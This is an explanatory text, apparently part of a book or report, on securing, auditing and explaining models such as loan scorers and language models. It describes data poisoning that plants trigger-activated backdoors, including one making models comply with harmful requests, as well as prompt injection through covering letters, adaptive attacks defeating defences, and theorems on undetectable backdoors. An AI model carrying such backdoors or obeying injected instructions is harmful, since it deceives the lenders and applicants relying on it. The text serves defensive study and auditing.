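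## Can a model be shown to be secure?

To test a model for security, a lender has to consider inputs that somebody designed to make the model fail. It can test for bias with ordinary applications, because that test is about how the model treats ordinary applicants. A model that is right about nearly all of a million past applications may still approve anyone who knows which digits to change.

### Four kinds of attack

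Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks on models for the US standards agency NIST. According to the OECD's summary, they distinguish attackers who want to put a system out of action, corrupt its results or extract private information. Someone who relies on a model that others built has four main ways to end up with corrupted results:

- *Altered inputs*: someone changes an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong.
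- *Poisoned training data*: someone plants misleading examples in the data the model learns from.
- *Backdoors*: someone gives the model hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Poisoning is one way to do this, but a dishonest developer can also do it directly.
- *Prompt injection*: someone places instructions for a language model in material that it will read.

A loan applicant could alter an input or write instructions into a covering letter, but poisoning a model requires some influence over its training data. Whoever trains the model has the most power to plant a backdoor, and for many small banks a vendor does the training.

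### How few poisoned documents are enough

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can put text on the internet. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase.

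At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. At 0.1 per cent, the share in an earlier study, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

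The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

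However, writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. A similar backdoor slowly weakened when they kept training one model on clean text.

### Instructions in a covering letter

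Some researchers hide a request for a favourable review in their papers, in case the reviewer uses a language model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as a popular example of prompt injection. A loan applicant could try the same with a lender's model. The damage can be worse if the model can act. An email assistant, for instance, could delete its user's messages after reading a manipulated PDF.

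Defences have repeatedly looked adequate until researchers tried harder to break them. By mid-2025 the leading models resisted the fixed sets of attacks used by researchers. Later that year, a team attacked twelve defences with a program that adapted to each one, raising its success rate from almost zero to over 90 per cent. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks reused from a public competition worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then used teams of AI agents to search for new attacks. Some of these worked against even the most robust models tested, and attacks succeeded more often when the attacking agents were more capable. The Gemini models were tested without the extra protections Google adds to its finished products, so those products may be more resistant.

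*AutoDojo* (2026) found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. One program for detecting injections stopped every fixed attack on a model, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Some defences built into the surrounding system still gave protection.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

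Such a check suits secrets, because a program can search for a stored password, but it can't determine whether the model wrote "approve" because of the applicant's finances or because of a sentence in the covering letter. A lender would be safer using the language model only to extract figures from documents, because an officer can compare those figures with the originals.

### A guarantee against small changes

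All this evidence comes from attacks that somebody has tried, and a better attack may always follow. For small changes to an input, mathematicians can sometimes prove that no attack will work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did this for a method that turns any classifier into a more stable one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the noise level.
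2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the more common one with probability *p*. Then no change to the input smaller than the *certified radius*

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With a noise level of 0.5 and a probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

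The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. If the loan model takes income and debt in units of 10,000, a radius of 0.64 means 6,400. An applicant who misstates both by 4,000 changes the input by about 5,700, which can't alter the result. Misstating both by 5,000 changes the input by about 7,100, which might alter the result.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the least stable model that would still give the same answer with probability *p*. If someone moves the input by a distance *d*, the probability of that answer falls at worst to

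Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*)

The result stays the same as long as this probability is above one half, which is true for every *d* smaller than *R*. In the example, a shift of 0.4 leaves a probability of at least 68 per cent. Since the least stable model could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from *p* and *σ* alone. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so it also covers large neural networks.

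People close to a lender's limit get a weak guarantee. The applicant with a predicted risk of 21 per cent was just above the limit of 20 per cent. With a noise level of 0.5, the logistic regression would refuse about 61 per cent of the noisy copies of this application, which gives a radius of only about 1,350. The small radius is correct, because reporting about 1,050 less debt and 840 more income would bring the applicant to the limit.

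Smoothing also makes a model less accurate, because noise hides useful details. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Certified radius | Correct without an attack | Provably correct against any change within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

These are small changes. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 each, on a scale from 0 to 255.

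In practice *p* is unknown, so a program has to estimate a safe lower limit for it from the noisy copies. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set in advance. The formula covers small changes to numbers, but not a different postcode or a reworded letter. It also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a dishonest developer has made the model wrong about one applicant and about everyone with similar figures, most of the noisy copies will get the same wrong answer.

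### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train its loan model. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves them. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate, because hardly any of them contain the details that trigger the backdoor.

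One of their theorems applies to a bank that can only query the model. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Under that assumption, a developer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient method will find even one input on which the clean and altered models differ. Seeing other people's manipulated applications would not help the bank or a rival fraudster make new ones.

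Another theorem applies even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed during training. The developer can use the agreed data and training procedure, and cheat only in choosing the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve in practice, no efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

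Lenders don't use this kind of network, but other researchers have since extended the theory to more realistic ones. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for ordinary, already trained image classifiers. They assume that Sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard to solve. On one set of images, their backdoor worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and three existing detection programs did little better than guessing. The altered models were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, but a buyer who never saw the original wouldn't notice the loss.

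Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that in some deep networks even unlimited computing power would hardly help to detect a backdoor from the weights. Their proof assumes that the first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights, that the later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Unlike the backdoor in the bank example, this one lets its owner find very different inputs that give almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 backdoors that withstand inspection of the weights. People without the secret could find manipulated inputs at least as strong as those the secret provides.

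These theorems mean that a buyer can't rule out a backdoor because a scanner found none. They also mean that no test of a finished model can certify in general that small changes to an input won't fool it, since a backdoored model may look exactly like a robust one. The theorems show that a dishonest vendor could plant such a backdoor, but they aren't evidence that any vendor has.

Retraining the model a little doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a developer can rewrite any neural network so that the usual method of training no longer changes it, while Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor only in some cases. The bank could instead supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the vendor trained the model with them. This would work if the vendor only provided computing power, but not if the vendor also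 decided how to train the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands, which removes germs without their knowing whether there were any.

Their method resembles a way of getting correct sums from a faulty calculator. Suppose the calculator works with the numbers 0 to 99 and starts again at 0 after 99, so that 87 + 85 gives 72. It is wrong on 15 per cent of problems, and someone may have sabotaged 27 + 45 in particular. Instead of entering that sum, the user picks a random number, say 60, and enters 27 + 60, which gives 87, and 45 − 60, which gives 85. Adding these on the calculator gives 72, the right answer. Each of the three problems looks random on its own, so the saboteur can't have prepared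 for them. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 39 per cent, so the user can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common result.

With a model, the user asks about random cases and uses the answers to work out the answer for the real case. This requires the correct answers to follow a known kind of pattern. If they are nearly a linear function of the inputs, the user can pick two random cases on a straight line through the real one, extrapolate from the model's answers to the real case, and repeat this several times. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The user needs only query access to the model but must know how the inputs are distributed, and the theorems assume simple distributions. The model must also be accurate on average, which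 the user can check on a random sample.

The theorems assume nothing else about the model, so it doesn't matter how the backdoor got there. But errors can grow, so the basic method for linear functions requires the model's answers in most cases to be about 20 × *n* times more accurate than the answer the user wants, where *n* is the number of inputs. For a model with 20 inputs, that is about 400 times.

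A lender would gain little from this method at present. Defaults may not follow such a simple pattern, and if they do, a lender with thousands of past loans could fit a simple model itself, without the vendor. The method is more useful when the user has few examples with known outcomes. Nobody has identified a pattern that would make it work for language models.

### Recovering a trigger from examples

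Some backdoors are weaker than the theory from 2022 might suggest. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples (the answers the model learns to give). The model has to learn from these examples which inputs count as triggers. If the attacker's training procedure can learn that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the backdoor won't work on new inputs.

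The proof assumes that the defender has the weights, knows the training procedure, and has representative examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. It also assumes that the attacker hasn't influenced the model in any other way, such as by choosing its random numbers or editing its weights.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacked models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. When the rule was designed to be too hard to learn, neither did better than chance. Three backdoors from earlier research also gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

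A buyer who knows of no triggers has no examples to start from. In one experiment, Kaneko generated examples with an existing search program. This worked for simple and moderately complex triggers but mostly failed for the most complex one, which required ten particular strings to appear together. Reconstructing a trigger rule doesn't remove the backdoor, although it would help the buyer block suspicious inputs.

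### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

The theorems concern different tasks, and make different assumptions about how the backdoor got into the model:

| Result | How the backdoor got in | Main assumptions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, query access | The developer altered the model | One-way functions exist | No efficient method can detect it |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, full access | The developer chose the random numbers | Lattice problems are hard, and the network is of a special kind | No efficient method can detect it |
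| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | In any way | Correct answers follow a known kind of pattern | The user can remove it without detecting it |
| Kaneko | Through the labels of poisoned data | The defender has the weights and examples of triggers | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

A developer who chooses the random numbers used in training can hide a secret in them that no efficient method can detect from the weights and the training data. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that anyone who has seen a single manipulated input can manipulate any other. Their theorem is about detecting a backdoor without such examples, whereas Kaneko's defender already has them. An attacker who controls only the labels has to train the model to follow the trigger rule, so the rule must be learnable. A user can remove a backdoor without detecting it, by not asking the model directly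 about the case that the attacker may have prepared.

A buyer is therefore better off if an outsider poisoned an honest developer's data than if the developer is dishonest. But the buyer usually can't tell which is the case, or whether either is.

### Whether openness makes models safer

Outsiders need the weights to use Kaneko's method, and they need the training data to search it for poison. But attackers can use whatever a developer publishes too. They can practise on their own copy of a model without the developer noticing, and some attacks require the weights. They can also plant a backdoor in the copy and share it on a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Google fears that if it named its data sources, people would know where to plant poison.

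Three models with published weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, resisted prompt injection poorly in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, although they do well on ordinary benchmarks. Their developers may have put less effort into training them to resist it, so the result doesn't show that publishing their weights made them vulnerable.

Cryptographers generally favour openness, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. This works well for encryption because a key is short and its owner can replace it. A model has no such key, and its weaknesses are part of its weights. The developer of a closed model can correct a weakness for all users at once, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

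Researchers face a similar choice about what to publish. Souly and colleagues published their finding about the 250 documents but withheld code and data that could help attackers. Anthropic argues that publishing the finding favours defenders, because they can inspect the data after the attacker has acted. It adds that the main difficulty for attackers has always been getting documents into a company's training data, rather than the number needed.

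Kurakin and colleagues report that most researchers who build adaptive attacks don't release their programs for fear of misuse, so others can't repeat the tests on new models. The only such program Kurakin's team could obtain rarely succeeded, even against older models. A buyer who wants to know how well a new model withstands the strongest attacks therefore has to trust the few people who can run them.

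Openness also helps competitors copy a model, which is one commercial reason for secrecy. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a developer could use the backdoor they describe to prove who trained a model, by revealing two inputs that nobody else could have found. Anyone could run the inputs to check the claim. This wouldn't prevent copying, but it might make some developers more willing to publish. Buyers would then have to accept a hidden pattern in the model and trust the developer to use it only as a signature.

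How much a developer should disclose depends on who receives the information. If a lender published its model's weights, applicants could work out which figures to misstate. If it gave the weights to a regulator in confidence, the regulator could inspect the model without making fraud easier. Even a full inspection, though, might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

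## Can outsiders check a model they cannot open?

A lender that won't publish its model can still let others check it. It can show the model to an auditor in confidence, or publish cryptographic evidence that anyone can verify without seeing the weights. An auditor can look into almost anything, but the public has to trust the auditor. The cryptographic evidence requires less trust but supports much narrower claims.

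### What auditors learn from different kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the developer lets the auditor see. Black-box access allows only queries, white-box access extends to the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

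A regulator with black-box access to the loan model could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, and would soon find applicants whom the model refuses at one address and approves at the other. With white-box access, the regulator could read the postcode weight directly. A large opaque model has no such weight, but the regulator could compute its gradients and use them to find inputs that make it fail. Without access to the weights, the regulator would have to estimate the gradients from many queries. Neither kind of access would reveal that one branch records defaults earlier than the others. The regulator would need the lender's documentation or a conversation with its staff to discover that.

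Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are a poor basis for declaring a model sound. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them. Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, saying there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more modest case, calling black-box access the necessary minimum. It points out that black-box tests show how the system behaves and work for any kind of model, and that this access carries less risk than deeper access.

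These positions conflict mainly when an auditor finds no problems and has to say what that means, because the result is more convincing if the auditor had deeper access to the model.

Developers worry that deeper access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who examine nuclear facilities on site.

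### Who pays the auditor and who may read the findings

Audits of leading AI models rarely go this deep. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Some could query a model before its release, but seldom more than a few weeks before. American and British government institutes and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research received deeper access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As far as Brundage and colleagues know, even this access was limited to queries, some unpublished documents, the models' written reasoning, one staff interview, versions of models without the usual refusals, and private assurances from the companies.

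One proposal defines four levels of assurance for audits. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is among the first audits to reach the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

Developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and largely set the terms. Confidential contracts determine what evaluators may examine and publish. In one case, METR saw the full version of a safety document and could say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. Evaluators get their money from philanthropy and from the companies they assess, and those that publish harsh findings may lose access to the next model.

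Financial auditing has had the same problem. At Enron, for example, auditors depended on a few large clients for most of their income. Insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, could pay for AI audits instead, or regulators could pay from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence about which works. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the practice well but also have an interest in more auditing.

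The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to undergo independent evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Finding them may be difficult, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of such models full-time.

An audit can also go out of date quickly. Companies update their models during tests, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. Evaluators often can't tell, so their findings may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

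### How a proof ties an answer to one model

Cryptography can establish which model produced an answer. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes a typical procedure:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of all the weights. Changing any weight would change the fingerprint, and finding other weights with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
2. The user submits an input.
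3. The provider runs the model and returns the output with a proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output.
4. The user's computer checks the proof against the published fingerprint.

The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it. Many proof systems for large models do so with a method called sumcheck, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, count among the main building blocks of such proofs. The loan model can illustrate it. For the applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, the score *z* has four terms. Multiplied by 10 to avoid decimals, they are:

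| | Left column | Right column | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −10 (constant) | −16 (income) | −26 |
| Bottom row | 10 (debt) | 3 (postcode) | 13 |

Suppose the lender has committed to these four numbers and claims that they add up to −13. The check then works as follows:

1. The lender sends the row totals, −26 and 13. The applicant checks that they add up to −13.
2. The applicant picks a random number *r*, say 5, and mixes the rows by adding (1 − *r*) times the top one to *r* times the bottom one. The totals give −4 × (−26) + 5 × 13 = 169.
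3. The lender mixes the rows' entries in the same way and sends the results, 90 for the left column and 79 for the right. The applicant checks that they add up to 169.
4. The applicant picks another random number, say 3, and mixes the columns, which gives −2 × 90 + 3 × 79 = 57.
5. The lender uses its commitment to prove that the four original numbers, mixed in this way, do give 57.

A lender claiming a total of −8 would have to send false row totals, such as −21 and 13. These mix to 149 instead of 169, so the lender would have to lie about the columns too. The final number would then not match the commitment unless a random number happened to cancel the error. Real systems draw from so many numbers that such a cancellation practically never happens.

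The method saves no work with four terms, but doubling the number of terms adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds. A complete proof must also show that each term is the right weight times the right input. For steps that aren't sums, such as converting *z* into a probability, the proof can use a table of permitted inputs and outputs. The row totals in this example reveal information about the weights that a zero-knowledge version would hide.

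### What the applicant learns from the proof

If the lender publishes a single fingerprint and all applicants check their proofs against it, they know that the lender scored them all with the same model, rather than using a harsher one for some. The applicant also knows that the 21 per cent risk follows from the income, debt and postcode in the file, and can correct these if they are wrong.

But the proof doesn't show that the model is accurate or fair. A lender could commit to a formula that calculates risk from people's birthdays and correctly prove every result. A proof would be just as valid for a model that has a backdoor or gives postcodes unjustified weight. Wang's system doesn't cover how the provider trained the model or whether anyone poisoned its data.

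### Proofs of accuracy and fairness

The lender can also commit to a set of test cases. Without showing anyone the weights or the borrowers' records, it might prove that its model correctly predicted the outcomes of 900 of 1,000 past loans, or that it wrongly flagged the same share of reliable payers in two groups.

Such a proof is only as informative as the data. The lender could leave out self-employed borrowers, for whom its model works badly, include the loans it used for training, or even invent records. The fingerprint shows that the data have not changed since the lender committed to them, but not where they came from, so somebody else has to vouch for their origin. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by choosing the test cases after the lender has committed to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for proving how well a committed language model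 performs on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the operations that the method covers took 131 seconds.

*FairZK* (2025) calculates limits on a model's unfairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, so it needs no test cases. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. Users have to trust the summary information instead of a dataset and accept the system's measure of fairness.

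A lender could also prove that one model is fair but use another. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) addresses this with a system called OATH, which guarantees that the provider answers the vast majority of its clients' queries with the certified model.

### How long proofs take

For large language models, proofs have become much faster. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds for a text of 2,048 tokens. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a system that proved 4,096 tokens from a larger model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Anthropic announced another system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and the company Attestable has published figures for its own. Each ran on a single graphics processor:

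| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | 5 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | 19 MB |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different processors and prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices and the point where the model stops. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore intends it for models whose weights are already public.

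Generating a proof still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. A typical loan model is far smaller than the models these systems handle, so the overhead should matter much less to a lender.

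Users of language models also get a slightly different model. Processors round decimals differently depending on how they group the calculations, so two runs of the same model can give different answers even when nobody cheats. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. Solberg's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

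Proving how a developer trained a model is harder. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as running it, even when the training changes only a small part of the model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that requires less computation. The provider commits to every intermediate number in a calculation and reveals only a sample of them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with 7 billion weights. But the method's security depends on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces, which is weaker support than a mathematical proof.

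### Trusting a chip maker instead

A provider can avoid most of this work by running the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't normally read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how outsiders can use remote attestation to check what is running there. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code and data loaded into the environment and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user then compares this fingerprint with the expected one.

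Running an audit inside a protected area of a processor is particularly useful when the auditor and the lender both have information to keep private. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the provider loads its model into the protected area and the auditor loads the test program and data. The processor runs the tests and signs the results, which go into a public registry. A regulator could test a lender's model this way without seeing the weights or revealing the test cases, and applicants could later check that the lender was using the tested model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites work that uses the same approach to certify performance, fairness and safety with much less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs.

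Attestation requires everyone to trust the chip maker's design and keys. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA does not promise to protect its H100 processor against sophisticated physical attacks. That matters if the lender keeps the machine in its own building, because the party with the most reason to cheat then has physical access. Like a proof of output, attestation shows which model ran but not whether the model is any good.

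### Testing whether a service runs the model it advertises

Few services offer proofs or attestation, so customers may have only the answers to go by. A small bank might pay for a leading language model and sometimes get a cheaper substitute. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect such substitutions and found it difficult from queries alone, for instance when a service switches models for only some requests. They suggest secure hardware as a possible solution.

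Some substitutions are easier to find. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often at lower prices or in regions where the official service isn't available. Of 24 connections tested, 11 failed a check that compared them with the official models, and another three differed substantially. These services are not typical of the market, and a failed check suggests substitution but doesn't prove it.

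The difficulty is that honest services also differ from one another. They choose their own settings, such as the *temperature*, which determines how often a model picks less likely words. The company TokenRhythm Technologies developed a test that allows for this, described in *API-TAIL* (2026). It requires the advertised model's weights and works in three steps:

1. Collect 200 responses and use the advertised model to calculate how surprising each one is:

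   *score* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

2. Find the temperature at which the scores average as close to zero as possible. This removes differences that affect all the responses alike.
3. Count the responses that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than an honest service would produce.

A substitute that answers one request in ten leaves most scores normal but makes a few very high. On 26 services that appeared honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a substitute answered a tenth of the requests, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. The test did worst when the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, Qwen, run on the developer's own service with its ordinary settings. It never caught this substitute when it answered a tenth of the requests, and caught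 it only 7 per cent of the time when it answered a quarter.

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees, plus a few minutes of computing. But customers can't use the test on a closed model because they don't have its weights. A loan applicant who has been refused can't use it either, because they see only one decision.

The table compares these methods:

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Whom or what the user must still trust |
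|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box audit | Failures on the inputs tried | Queries and the auditor's time | The auditor, and the provider to keep using the tested model |
| Audit with weights, data and staff | More failures, and often their causes | Weeks of expert work and secure access | The auditor, and the provider to show everything relevant |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | The committed model gave this output | Up to about 95 times the computing for large language models | Whoever says the committed model is good |
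| Zero-knowledge proof of accuracy or fairness | The committed model's result on particular data | Seconds to minutes in the examples above | Whoever supplied the data and chose the measure |
| Attestation by secure hardware | A particular program and model ran | Little extra computing | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine |
| Statistical test for substitution | The service probably runs a different model | Under 16 cents in fees, plus computing | The source of the weights used for comparison |

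## Do explanations help people trust the right predictions?

A loan officer reviewing a model's recommendation seldom has an audit report to consult but may well have an explanation. The explanation is supposed to help the officer accept the model's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones, but it might instead make the officer accept more of both.

These effects are easy to confuse, because accepting more of everything can also improve decisions. Suppose a model recommends approval or refusal and is right about 80 of 100 applications. An officer who accepts 80 per cent of the right recommendations and 80 per cent of the wrong ones accepts 64 right ones and rejects 4 wrong ones, which makes 68 correct decisions. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates to 90 per cent, the officer makes 72 + 2 = 74 correct decisions. That is six more than before, although the officer is no better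 at spotting mistakes, and always following the model would have produced 80.

### Felt trust and appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with a model's advice. People over-rely on a model when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Their reliance is appropriate if they can tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly.

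Most of these studies ask people to decide once alone and again after seeing the model's advice. If a person and the model agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person judged the advice or simply had the same opinion. Researchers therefore often look only at disagreements and calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong and the model right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
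- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right and the model wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A good explanation should raise both rates. If it raises the first and lowers the second, it has only made people more compliant.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measurements. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which information about an expert system gave people a more accurate idea of its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

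### The apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, that tested whether people make better use of a model they can read. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. They all saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The two-fact version added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

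People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the longer formula's predictions, even though relying on the model more would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the model, but their estimates did not reflect this.

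The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. The formula was the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation can't have caused the difference.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some people got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price, but with it there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment.

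These participants received a flat fee, so they lost nothing by being wrong.

### A model about as good as its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, paid people extra for correct answers. They also addressed a weakness in earlier studies, in which explanations had improved people's decisions but the model alone would have done better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Such gains could come entirely from people accepting more of the model's advice.

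The researchers therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

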